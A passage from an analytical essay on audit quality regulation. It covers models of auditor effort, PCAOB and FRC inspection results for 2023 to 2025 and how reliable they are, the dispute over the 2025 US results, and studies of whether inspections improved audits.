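where *e* is expertise. The first part is the benefit of the extra work and is positive. The second is negative, because expertise improves audits and stricter standards reduce it. If the second part is larger, clients pay higher fees for worse audits.

For instance, an expert might send 60 confirmation letters for a risky client and 10 for a safe one. Under a minimum of 25, the expert sends 60 and 25. If the minimum rises to 50, expertise changes only whether the risky client gets 50 letters or 60, and the firm may stop paying to train people who can tell. It then sends 50 for both. The safe client gets a more thorough audit than before, and the risky client a less thorough one. (These numbers are invented too.)

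This argument depends mainly on the assumptions that standards cannot take account of everything an experienced auditor notices, and that clients do not directly pay auditors back for the cost of becoming experts. Gao and Zhang find that the best standard is stricter when auditors' interests differ more from investors', and looser when audits are more complex. They also warn that studies done soon after a rule changes will tend to favour strict rules, because expertise takes time to decline. In the published version, they add that stricter standards can benefit auditors at their clients' expense.

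The PCAOB's early standard on auditing internal controls, AS 2, required very detailed testing. In 2007 the PCAOB conceded that such specific requirements were unnecessary and could encourage a checklist approach, and it dropped many of them when it replaced AS 2 with AS 5.

### When stronger enforcement reduces audit work

Ewert and Wagenhofer (2016), in *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality*, looked at a regulator that checks companies' published accounts and never opens the audit file. In their model, a manager earns a bonus for reporting high profits and may inflate them. The auditor may catch this, and the regulator may catch what the auditor misses, in which case the auditor pays a penalty. When the manager reports high profits, the auditor's best level of effort is

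*g* = *b* × *s* × *c* / *k*

where *b* is the chance that the reported profit is inflated, *s* the strength of enforcement (the chance that the regulator uncovers the company's original figure), *c* the penalty for the auditor and *k* a measure of how expensive audit effort is.

Stronger enforcement raises *s*, but it also discourages managers from inflating profits, so *b* falls. Audit effort rises at first, then falls once the regulator's chance of finding the original figure passes a point somewhere above one half. With perfect enforcement, effort reaches zero because there is no manipulation left for the regulator to punish. Auditors in the model can also find honest errors in the accounting system, but the regulator cannot, so the accounts can get worse as enforcement gets stronger. The published version, *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Quality*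 (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2019), makes the more cautious claim that strong enforcement *can* replace audit work, depending on factors such as how much more auditors examine than the regulator does.

The argument applies only partly to file inspection. PCAOB inspectors fault missing work even if the company's managers are honest, so auditors would still have an incentive to do the work if manipulation fell. But they may keep doing work that no longer catches anything.

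### What to look for in the data

If firms mainly respond by polishing their files, deficiency rates should fall but auditors should miss just as many errors. Longer files or more hours would not show that audits had improved, since polishing can add both.

Effort should move to the areas that inspectors read. The example assumed that inspectors who chose the audit would look at the stock test, but they read only parts of a file. If they would read the revenue section 80% of the time and the leases section 10% of the time, skipping $40,000 of work on revenue would cost an expected $48,000, while skipping the same amount on leases would cost only $6,000. A firm with no way to polish the file would do the revenue work and skip the leases work. The American Accounting Association's *What Happens When Auditors Plan for the Inspector, Not the Risk?* describes an experiment with 182 experienced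 auditors on whether auditors plan their hours this way. In real audits, inspectors and auditors both concentrate on risky areas, so a more convincing test would be whether hours move when inspectors change their priorities.

Effort should also fall after a clean result, if a clean record brings lighter scrutiny. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, propose a model to measure this but have not yet estimated it. They assume that the PCAOB monitors a firm more closely if its last inspection found deficiencies. A firm then has two reasons to work hard: to avoid a finding now and to avoid closer monitoring later. In their set-up, the benefit of effort is

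monitoring intensity × reduction in the chance of a deficiency × (cost of a finding now + cost of closer monitoring later)

A clean record lowers the first term and leaves the others unchanged, so it weakens both reasons. In the spare-parts example, suppose the chance of inspection is 10% after a finding and 5% after a clean result. At 10%, a polished file costs $48,000 and the firm does the work. At 5%, it goes back to polishing. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* describes Daniel Aobdia's finding that firms spent more time on a client's later audits after a critical PCAOB report. This fits the prediction that firms do more work after a finding. Liu and Matsuno plan to infer effort from audit inputs such as hours, so they may have trouble distinguishing audit work from polishing.

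Finally, effort should rise where auditors can foresee an inspection and fall elsewhere. Firms can guess that inspectors are likely to choose the audit of a large, risky client. If inspectors will choose five of a firm's 100 audits and the firm can't predict which, each audit has a 5% chance of inspection, and if files are hard to fake, the firm does the work on all 100. If the firm can narrow the candidates to ten, each of those has a 50% chance, and the firm neglects the other 90.

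When files are easy to fake, predictability helps slightly, because the firm does the real work on ten files instead of polishing all 100. A firm that learns of an inspection only after issuing its opinion can no longer do the missing work in time and can improve only the paperwork. But if it guesses early enough which files will be inspected, all five inspected files will contain the full work, and the inspectors will see no sign that the firm skipped it on 90 others.

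## What the published grades measure

US deficiency rates have fallen sharply, which could mean that auditors are doing better work or only that they are improving their paperwork. In August 2026, the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. Its inspectors found a Part I.A deficiency, meaning too little evidence to support the audit opinion, in 8% of the Big Four audits they reviewed. The rate had been 20% in 2024 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023.

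In the UK, the FRC gave one of its top two grades to 79% of the 116 audits it inspected in 2025/26, the same share as the year before. However, it gave the lowest grade to only three audits, down from ten.

### The latest results

The table gives the number of deficient audits out of the number inspected at each US firm.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
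| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| **Big Four** | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The firms' figures come from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). They gave only a percentage for KPMG in 2025, 13% of 64 audits, which is about eight. The 2025 figures for EY and Deloitte match those in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026).

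The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the firms, reported in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the deficiency rate across all six fell by 13%. It evidently meant 13 percentage points, since the number of deficient audits fell by more than half, from 81 to 39.

The Big Four had 30 fewer deficient audits in 2025 than in 2024, and EY accounts for 15 of those. EY's results have swung before. Inspectors faulted 12 of its 56 audits in 2021 and 25 of 54 in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections*. A rate as low as 5% also has a precedent, since Deloitte's was 4% in 2020, when inspectors faulted two of its 53 audits.

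EY's results improved in 2025 even though inspectors looked at much the same parts of the file. They read the revenue section in 44 audits in 2024 and faulted nine, and in 2025 they read it in 42 and faulted one. The biggest change was in EY's testing of clients' internal controls. Inspectors found 13 audits in 2024 in which EY had not properly tested the controls it selected, and two in 2025. One of the three deficient audits in 2025 was of a technology company that had recorded no tax on some foreign earnings because it planned to keep the money abroad. EY's only check on the plan was to ask the managers about it.

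The share of audits that received one of the FRC's top two grades stayed at 79% overall, but it fell from 86% to 83% at the six largest firms and rose from 38% to 46% at the others. Inspectors found faults in 26% of the inventory work they read, down from 48%, but their key findings on impairment rose from seven to 11.

### How much a small sample can show

BDO's UK arm had the worst result among the six largest firms. The FRC inspected 14 of its audits and gave seven of them (50%) one of the top two grades. One more or one fewer audit in those grades would have moved the published figure by about seven percentage points. If the 14 were a random sample of BDO's audits, the 95% confidence interval for the share of good audits at the firm would run from about 23% to 77%.

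The evidence comparing BDO with its larger rivals is stronger. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each had at least 89% good audits, or at least 71 out of 79 between them. If BDO's audits were as good as theirs, a gap this wide would appear by chance only about one time in 800. BDO also scored 50% the year before. Its average audit is therefore very likely worse than the Big Four's, though the 14 files give little indication of how good it is.

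The fall in the number of audits given the lowest grade, from ten to three, is less convincing. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would still occur a little under 10% of the time. BDO's count alone fell from four to one.

The FRC seems to allow for this unevenly. When Forvis Mazars, with ten inspections, did worse than the year before, the FRC said it did not consider the drop a sign of declining quality. Yet it concluded from BDO's unchanged 50% that audits there had not improved as much as it expected, although it also considered recurring findings.

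In the US, inspectors read 64 files at each Big Four firm, so the intervals are narrower. EY's true rate could have been anywhere from about 18% to 41% in 2024 and from 1% to 13% in 2025. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the change. By the usual test, the falls at Deloitte, KPMG and PwC would not be statistically significant individually, but their combined fall from 17% to 9% would be.

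All these calculations assume that the inspected audits were chosen at random, but most were not. The calculations also leave out disagreement between inspectors, who might grade the same file differently. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Better audits, softer inspectors or a different sample

A change too large to be chance still needs an explanation. Leaving aside cases in which inspectors fault adequate work, the published rate is roughly

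*r* = *q* × *s*

where *q* is the share of inspected audits that really lacked evidence, and *s* the chance that inspectors notice the gap and the regulator keeps it in the report. Suppose that 25% of audits lacked evidence in 2024 and that 80% of those gaps reached the report, which gives the published 20%. The rate would drop to 8% if the share of inadequate audits fell to 10%. It would also drop to 8% if auditors changed nothing and only 32% of the gaps reached the report. A mixture would do as well, for instance 16% inadequate audits and a 50% chance of reporting each one.

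The published grades show what share of inspected audits were graded poor, but not what share of deficient audits the inspectors caught. That second share falls when inspectors become more lenient. It also falls when a firm gets better at polishing its files, even if the inspectors are as strict as before. A regulator could test for a change in strictness by mixing in files from earlier years, without telling the inspectors which ones they were or what grades they had received. If the old files now got better grades, the inspectors would have become more lenient.

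Grades can depend heavily on who inspects the audits and which audits they inspect, as the FRC's review shows. At the smaller firms that audit listed companies, the FRC gave good grades to 46% of the audits it inspected. The professional bodies inspected other audits by firms in the same group and rated 92% of them good or generally acceptable. The FRC suggested that the size and complexity of its own cases may explain part of the difference. The professional bodies may also be more lenient, but the two percentages are not enough to show whether they are.

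A different sample changes *q*. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year, because it may inspect a different mix of audits. But EY's broad mix was the same in 2024 and 2025. Each year, inspectors picked 48 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a "target team", which studies a few current topics, picked four. Deloitte's broad mix differed only by one more target-team audit in 2025. Seven more of Deloitte's inspected audits that year included a separate opinion on internal controls, which gave inspectors more to fault. The PCAOB does not name the companies whose audits were chosen for their risk, so outsiders can't rule out that those companies were easier to audit in 2025.

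The two US reports also make it possible to compare these methods of selection over three years.

| EY and Deloitte, 2023 to 2025 | Audits inspected | Deficient audits | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for risk | 277 | 60 | 22% |
| Chosen at random or by the target team | 93 | 7 | 8% |

Target-team reviews concentrate on a few topics, so they are less likely to find a fault. But even if all seven deficient audits in the second row were random picks, the deficiency rate for random picks would be only 10%. So the published rate for these two firms probably overstates how often their ordinary audits are deficient.

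The US figures do not fit easily with the FRC's finding of no significant difference between higher-risk and lower-risk audits. The FRC's sample may have been too small to show one. If 20 of the 103 audits at the largest firms had been lower-risk, and 19 of those were good compared with 67 of the other 83, the difference between 95% and 81% would still not be statistically significant. The two regulators may also define risk differently. For now, the FRC's result is weak evidence that selecting risky clients does not distort its grades, and the US figures are somewhat better evidence that such selection does distort the PCAOB's grades.

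### The dispute over the 2025 US results

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, does not believe that the Big Four improved this much in a year. He made his case in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, published on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog in September 2026.

Kramer first rules out luck. He puts the odds that EY's improvement was random at 1 in 6,000, and the odds for the Big Four as a whole at 1 in 14,000. (The AI model Claude did the calculation, and Kramer says he checked it.) A standard comparison of two proportions gives odds of the same order of magnitude. Strictly, these are the odds of so large a fall if the underlying rate had not changed, and they don't show what changed.

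Kramer accepts that the firms had been improving but argues that the 2025 rate fell further than the earlier trend would predict. Continuing the trend since 2022 would have given a 2025 rate of 17%, and continuing the trend since 2023 would have given 14%. The argument is weaker than it looks, because each trend rests on two or three yearly samples that are themselves uncertain. Once that uncertainty is included, the actual rate of 8% is about two standard errors (the typical size of a chance deviation) below the first projection, which is a little surprising, and about one below the second, which is unremarkable.

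The rest of his case is about the regulator. Since early 2025, the SEC has replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. In July 2026, the law firm King & Spalding told clients that there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings. The PCAOB published the previous year's results with a press release about the improvement and a staff study analysing it. This time, the PCAOB (2026) posted the six reports without comment.

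The Big Four reports all carried the same date in 2025, but in 2026 those on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Kramer infers that PwC and EY probably contested draft findings, and that the board may have removed some that its staff proposed. The SEC could also have overturned findings, but he considers this less likely because the PCAOB normally has to publish the undisputed parts of a report while the SEC reviews it, and it published no such partial versions.

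The route through the SEC exists in practice, since the PCAOB (2026) updated another inspection report that year after an SEC ruling. Kramer adds that the PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and asks whether they stayed out of decisions on EY's report, though he has no evidence that they took part.

The rates, the dates and the changes at the PCAOB are on record, but the claim that findings were removed is a guess. Kramer calls the idea of a whitewash one speculation piled on another, though he considers it even more speculative to credit the whole fall in the rates to four firms improving their audits at once.

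The timing counts against his main suggestion. The new chair and two other new members took office on 10 February 2026 (Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026)), after the fall had become visible. In September 2025, George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, told investors that early results showed fewer serious flaws at the six firms, and he credited the firms' own efforts (Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025)). A week later, EY forecast that its deficiency rate would be below 10% (Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025)).

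With 64 audits, a deficiency rate below 10% means at most six deficient audits, and the final report had three. If EY's forecast reflected what inspectors had told it, later lobbying could account for at most three of the fall of 15 in deficient audits. But EY may have made the forecast expecting to win some arguments, so lobbying could have removed more.

Inspectors could still have been going easier on the firms in 2025. Enforcement did slow that year. The PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits before its previous chair left in July, and five under Botic in the rest of the year, by Cornerstone Research's count. But inspectors still faulted 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)). The share of audits faulted also fell at BDO and Grant Thornton, but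 stayed above 30% at both. The PCAOB might have produced this pattern by trying to spare only the biggest firms, or without changing anything.

Neither the PCAOB nor the four firms appear to have answered Kramer publicly, and the law would prevent the PCAOB from discussing most of what he asks about. EY attributes its result directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff that it began in 2024. According to CFO Dive, EY standardised its audit process around the world, dropped steps it considered unnecessary, and spent more on training and pay. Its generative AI tools arrived only in 2026, so they cannot have contributed. In *A message from our leadership*, EY says it expects to maintain its audit quality.

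The dates fit EY's account reasonably well. The 2025 inspections covered audits of financial years that mostly ended in 2024, so the auditors did much of the work after the investment began. EY also had good reason to improve, since its deficiency rate had been the worst in the Big Four three years running. But a standardised process produces standardised files, which are easier for an inspector to follow. The deficiency rate would have fallen whether EY's spending improved the audits or mainly the paperwork.

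Some real improvement seems more likely than none, because the rate had already fallen from 26% to 20% in 2024, under a stricter board, and the 2025 fall began before the new board arrived. How much of the last 12 points of the fall is real remains unknown. Kramer suggests that clients' audit committees ask their auditor for the draft report, which firms are free to show them, and compare it with the published one. The committees could then see whether the board had removed findings, but not whether inspectors had written fewer of them.

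### Do bad grades go with wrong accounts?

Another way to test the grades is to check whether the audits that inspectors faulted were more likely to have let wrong accounts through. Daniel Aobdia did this in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, the working paper cited earlier, using confidential PCAOB data on 3,997 US audits from 2003 to 2012. Inspectors had faulted 27% of them. He tested whether inspectors more often faulted audits that also looked bad on measures researchers can calculate from public data.

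Inspectors' findings were correlated with some measures of audit quality. Inspectors were 11 percentage points more likely to have faulted an audit when the company restated its accounts for that year, after allowing for the company's size, industry and other features. They were seven points more likely to have done so when the company reported a profit just above zero, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures to avoid reporting a loss.

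Researchers often treat a "going concern" warning, in which the auditor doubts that the company can survive another year, as a sign of an independent auditor. But in Aobdia's data, audits with such a warning were more likely to have an inspection finding. He suggests that the warning works as a disclaimer, so an auditor who has issued one is less exposed to lawsuits and may do less work.

Even together, the public measures predicted findings poorly. Given one faulted audit and one clean audit chosen at random, a model using only these measures would rank the faulted one as riskier about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Aobdia describes the measures as explaining 15% of findings, meaning that they close 15% of the gap between a coin toss and perfect prediction. Once he accounts for the company's other features, the measures add only about 6%.

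The version published in 2019 is more positive about restatements. According to *The State of Audit Quality*, by Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, that version found restatements to be one of the strongest predictors of poor audit work and concluded that they are a strong measure. The two versions are compatible because restatements could be among the best predictors available and still be weak.

The working paper's figures also show that a clean inspection is poor evidence that the accounts were right. The restatement rates given at the start, 15% for faulted audits and 10% for the others, mean that nearly two-thirds of the audits of restated accounts had been inspected without a Part I.A finding. Some of those auditors may have done everything the standards require and been deceived. In other cases the error may have been in a part of the file that no inspector opened. Aobdia notes that inspectors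 read only selected areas, which weakens any link between findings and restatements.

### Why so few findings lead to restatements

The audit profession prefers to compare deficient audits with restatements. Vanessa Teitelbaum of the CAQ presented this comparison to company directors in *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?* (2024). Between 2009 and 2022, the PCAOB inspected 4,668 audits at the largest US firms and found 1,451 of them, or 31%, deficient. Only 37 of the inspected audits resulted in a "Big R" restatement, which corrects a material error. Even if all 37 were deficient, they would make up only 2.5% of the deficient audits. The CAQ counted one restatement from the 312 audits inspected in 2025.

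Inspectors cannot check a company's own books, so an inspector who reports no error has not confirmed the audit firm's opinion. Teitelbaum's claim that inspections confirm the firms' opinions 99% of the time therefore does not establish that inspectors raise false alarms.

The count of 37 restatements is also narrow. When the PCAOB classifies an audit's opinion as incorrect, it includes only restatements that arose from its inspection. Aobdia counted restatements with any cause and included less serious ones, which is largely why he found them in 15% of faulted audits instead of 2.5%.

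A count of restatements also leaves out wrong opinions on internal controls. In 2023 and 2024, inspectors found 40 of EY's audits deficient. The inspections led EY to revise its report on the client's controls in four of these audits. Only one of the four also led to restated accounts, so counting restatements alone would miss the other three.

More fundamentally, we should expect few restatements even if every finding is justified. In the invented example at the start, only 1.5% of the careless auditor's audits ended in a restatement, although that auditor missed 60% of material errors. So a rate of 2.5% among deficient audits could reflect very poor auditing of mostly honest companies, or good auditing of riskier ones, because inspectors choose most audits for their risk. To tell which, we would need to know how many companies had errors for the auditor to find.

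Doxey and colleagues argue that all this attention to process is misplaced. In their view, audit quality is the accuracy with which an audit identifies material misstatements, and procedures are only a means to that end. An auditor who does no work but gives a correct opinion, much like the printing firm's, troubles people only because that auditor would miss an error if there were one, they say, so the underlying concern is still accuracy. By this standard they find US audits very good. Big R restatements have been rare since 2007 compared with 5%, a common rule of thumb for the acceptable risk of a wrong opinion. (One of the four researchers holds a professorship named after Ernst & Young and acknowledges its financial support.)

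The researchers also tested what clients want by asking 17 audit committee members to choose between pairs of imaginary audit teams. A team's record of correct opinions influenced the choice more than its inspection results did, and about as much as how well it communicated. But the participants were told how many of each team's last ten opinions were right. No real committee can know that, because it can only see how many opinions have not yet been shown to be wrong.

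That difference matters if many misstatements stay hidden, and Doxey and colleagues review several attempts to estimate how many do. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied Arthur Andersen's former clients, which came under much closer scrutiny after the firm collapsed. From what that scrutiny revealed, they estimated that 41% of companies were materially misstating their accounts before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and 10% were committing securities fraud. Zakolyukina modelled chief executives' incentives and estimated that between 2% and 22% of them misstate earnings each year.

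When Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg asked executives directly, none admitted to financial statement fraud at their company in the past five years. They then used a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true, so that nobody can tell which ones. By comparing the totals for lists with and without a statement about fraud, they estimated that 12.4% of the executives' companies had committed it, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.2% to 23.6%.

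These estimates vary widely and depend on strong assumptions. The Andersen figures describe a period that ended more than 20 years ago, and the executives' answers are compatible with almost no fraud. Doxey and colleagues accept that some fraud goes undetected, but doubt that it is common. They point out that researchers studied 6,702 cases in which the SEC questioned companies about their accounts, and only 211 restatements seemed related to the questions. For 2004 to 2021, they count 4,412 audits that the PCAOB found deficient and 233 restatements, about 5% as many.

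This is their best argument, because a deficiency is supposed to lead to a further check. When inspectors find that an auditor skipped necessary work, the firm has to address the gap, often by doing the work late. If four in ten companies still had materially wrong accounts, these checks should find far more errors than they do. The figures therefore make the highest estimates for recent years hard to believe.

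They do less to rule out fraud at a few percent of companies, because the firm that checks the old audit would suffer most from finding an error. The firm also does only the work that the inspectors found missing, so the furniture wholesaler's forged delivery dockets would probably go undetected again.

The rarity of restatements does not show that the 1,451 deficient audits were sound, since restatements would also be rare if a careless auditor had honest clients. It also does not show that inspectors were wrong to fault those audits, because they were judging the auditor's evidence, not whether the accounts were accurate. Comparing faulted audits with clean ones over several years would provide better evidence. Aobdia did this and found a real but modest difference.

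The difference in restatement rates between faulted and clean audits is too small for restatements to settle the argument over the 2025 results. In Aobdia's data, companies restated after 15% of faulted audits and 10% of clean ones. At those rates, about 28 of the 256 companies whose Big Four audits were inspected would eventually restate if 20% of the audits were really deficient, and about 27 would if only 8% were.

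## Natural experiments on whether inspection improved audits

A deficiency rate can fall because auditors write better files, but better files alone don't change the profit a client reports or how investors react to it. Several researchers have therefore studied companies' accounts and the people who use them to see what changed when inspections began.

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that came under inspection with the change over the same period in a similar group that did not. The second change estimates how the first group would have changed without inspection, so the difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of inspection.

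Suppose the share of companies with suspicious profit figures fell from 20% to 12% among clients of inspected auditors and from 20% to 17% among other companies. The estimated effect of inspection would be a reduction of five percentage points, assuming that the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without inspection. Regulators did not choose at random which auditors to inspect first, so researchers use national borders and the inspection calendar to find comparable groups.

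### Auditors that inspectors could not reach

US law requires the PCAOB to inspect every auditor of a company registered with the SEC, including auditors abroad, but some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. By 2021 the PCAOB had inspected firms in 53 foreign jurisdictions and still faced severe limits in China and Hong Kong, according to *PCAOB international inspections*.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these refusals as a natural experiment. He compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments barred inspection. All had SEC-registered clients, and he found no difference between the two groups before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more material weaknesses, which are flaws in a company's internal controls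 serious enough to let a material error through. Their clients also showed fewer signs of "earnings management", in which managers adjust the figures to reach the profit they want. The pattern held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

Researchers usually look for earnings management in accruals, the part of profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash, such as a sale the customer will pay for next month. Managers have to estimate many accruals, so they can shade them more easily than a bank balance. A common method, the Jones model, predicts a normal level for each company:

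*accruals* = *a* + *b* × *growth in sales* + *c* × *plant and equipment* + *residual*

with every term divided by the company's total assets. The residual, known as "abnormal" or "discretionary" accruals, is what the model cannot explain. A large residual can be a sign of manipulation. It can also come from an honest retailer that had an unusual year because it gave its customers longer to pay.

Lamoreaux's other two measures are counts of warnings, which an auditor under scrutiny may issue just to be safe. Suppose 20 out of 100 struggling companies will fail within a year. Before inspections, an auditor might warn about 30 of the 100 and be right about 15. Once inspectors arrive, the auditor might warn about 50 and be right about 18. Warnings have risen by two-thirds, but 17 of the 20 additional ones are false alarms. Inspectors in Aobdia's data also faulted audits with such warnings more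 often, so more warnings do not clearly mean better audits. Caution is a less obvious explanation for the change in accruals, so that result is more persuasive.

The design's weakest point is its comparison group. Countries that kept American inspectors out differ in many ways from countries that admitted them, and something other than inspection may have changed in only one group after inspections started.

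China opened its audit firms to PCAOB inspectors in 2022, so researchers can now run the comparison in reverse, using auditors that the PCAOB previously could not inspect. They will have to separate the effect of inspection from that of a 2020 US law, under which Chinese companies faced removal from American exchanges if China kept refusing inspections.

Inspection could improve only the audits that inspectors might review, or it could change how a firm does all its work. In *PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality*, Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017) studied the PCAOB's first inspections of foreign audit firms. They found lower abnormal accruals among those firms' US-listed clients, and that the clients' accounting figures became more closely related to their share prices. The second effect is measured against other clients of the same auditor, so Gipper and colleagues describe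 it as confined to the inspected clients.

But a comparison between clients of the same audit firm cannot detect an improvement that they all share. If figures improved by ten points for clients covered by inspection and by seven for the others, the estimated effect would be three points. The result therefore shows that inspection did more for the clients it covered, but not whether the others gained too.

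*Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (2015), an early draft by Nemit Shroff, suggests that inspection improved audits. Shroff studied foreign companies that were not registered with the SEC. The PCAOB had no power to inspect their audits, but it had inspected their auditors because they had other clients that were SEC-registered. He compared these companies with similar ones in the same country whose auditors had no SEC-registered clients. After the inspections, accruals became more reliable in the first group. If this is right, inspectors who read a few files can improve audits they will never see, which is what the deterrence argument for inspection requires.

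### Warnings about internal controls

An auditor who finds a material weakness in a client's internal controls has to give an "adverse" opinion, meaning that the controls do not work. Clients dislike these opinions, so an auditor has some reason not to search thoroughly for weaknesses.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, tested whether criticism from inspectors improved these audits. PCAOB inspectors criticised control audits more at some firms, and in some years, than in others. The researchers allowed for lasting differences between firms and for anything that affected all firms in the same year. After inspectors found a higher rate of deficiencies in a firm's control audits, the firm issued more adverse opinions. It also charged higher fees, which is consistent with its teams doing more work.

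To test whether the extra adverse opinions were justified, DeFond and Lennox looked at companies whose accounts for the same period contained misstatements. Controls that failed to prevent a misstatement were probably weak, and auditors did issue more adverse opinions to these companies.

This check alone cannot rule out the possibility that auditors simply became more cautious. An auditor who issued twice as many adverse opinions to every type of client would also issue twice as many to companies with misstatements. Ruling out caution requires showing that deserved warnings rose by more than undeserved ones. In the 2015 draft of the paper, DeFond and Lennox concluded that the increase was not just the result of auditors becoming more conservative. An adverse opinion may also lead a company to search its books and find errors that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so some warnings might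 look deserved partly because the auditor gave them.

Inspectors also did not criticise firms at random. A firm that has an unusually bad year may improve the next year whatever inspectors do, much as EY's deficiency rate has risen and fallen. Even so, this study comes closer to testing file inspection than most of the others, because it links criticism of one kind of work to a later change in the same kind of work. A new law that applied to every firm at once could not easily produce that pattern.

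### How strongly investors react to profits

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett took a different approach and measured whether investors believed the accounts more. If investors suspected the furniture wholesaler of inventing sales, a record profit would not move its share price much. The researchers estimated how much share prices moved for a given surprise in earnings:

*change in share price* = *ERC* × *earnings surprise* + *other influences*

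The surprise is the difference between a company's actual earnings per share and analysts' median forecast. The price change is the stock's movement over three days around the announcement, minus the overall market's movement. The earnings response coefficient (ERC) should be higher when investors trust the numbers.

For the large audit firms, Gipper and colleagues compared 4,289 companies with US auditors to 579 US-listed foreign companies with foreign auditors that the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. Both groups traded on the same exchanges, and most of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's other rules took effect for both at the same time. In the years before inspection, their earnings response coefficients (ERCs) followed similar trends.

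The limited inspections of 2003 had a weak effect. It was not statistically significant when the researchers measured it from the end of the inspectors' fieldwork, and only marginally significant when they measured it from publication of the reports. The effect became clear after the first full inspections in 2004. In the most conservative version of the main analysis, an earnings surprise of 1% on the study's scale moved the share price by 3.7% before inspection and about 4.4% afterwards, an increase of 19.5%.

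Other events in those years could have raised earnings response coefficients (ERCs) at American companies. After Enron, companies might have tried to reassure investors without any push from a regulator. Arthur Andersen's former clients had the most reason to do so, but the increase in ERCs was not concentrated among them. New rules on internal controls could also have made accounts more credible, but the effect was even stronger at companies exempt from the requirement for a separate audit of their controls.

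The researchers ran a second test on small audit firms, whose first inspections the PCAOB spread over three years. They compared US companies whose auditors had been inspected with US companies whose auditors were still waiting, so they no longer needed foreign companies for comparison. Few of these first inspections coincided with the start of other Sarbanes-Oxley rules. ERCs rose again. This sample is much smaller, with 1,338 annual observations. Firms that were still waiting may also have learned from those inspected first, which would make the estimate too low.

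The strength of the findings depended on how the researchers treated extreme earnings surprises. When they allowed for fixed differences between companies, the effect shrank substantially or lost significance in some versions. They attribute this to having only about four years of data per company, and the effect came back when they used six. Two of the three researchers had worked with the PCAOB, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an economic adviser, although the PCAOB did not fund the study.

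The main weakness is that the earnings response coefficient (ERC) measures investors' belief in reported earnings, so it would also rise if inspection impressed investors without changing what auditors did. Gipper and colleagues chose it because they reasoned that auditors might spend more time on documentation that investors do not value, and a rise in the ERC is some evidence against that. But investors cannot see the audit, and they knew about the new regulator mainly from its reports, the law and the news.

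### What lenders and clients did

Shroff's draft offers a rare way to distinguish an improvement in companies' accounts from an increase in trust in them. The PCAOB took an average of 863 days after inspecting the foreign auditors in his sample to publish its reports. Accruals improved soon after the inspection, but in the draft Shroff found no change in companies' borrowing or investment until the PCAOB published the report. The accounts therefore seem to have improved well before lenders were willing to lend more because of them.

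In the published version, *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (2019), Shroff focused on auditors that received a report without deficiencies. Their clients raised additional outside capital equal to 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger for companies that were short of finance and in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. A PCAOB report is probably more useful to lenders when they have little other information, so the same effect may not appear in the US or the UK.

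American clients paid much less attention to the reports. Lennox and Pittman's *Auditing the auditors* (2010) examined whether criticism from the PCAOB made audit firms lose business. According to the business publication *CFO*, an early version of the study compared 483 inspection reports published over two years with changes in the firms' market shares. Lennox and Pittman concluded that clients did not regard the reports as a useful signal of audit quality.

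This is not evidence that inspection failed to improve audits. In the early version of their paper, Lennox and Pittman believed that the PCAOB helped auditors correct their work, but that clients could not tell this from its reports. Under the older system of peer review, clients could learn something about a firm's quality controls from its report. Lennox and Pittman found that these reports had been useful mainly for the kind of information that PCAOB inspectors do not publish, and inferred that outsiders now knew less about audit firms than before.

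If clients do not leave after a finding, most of the deterrent must come from lower pay and the cost of remedial work.

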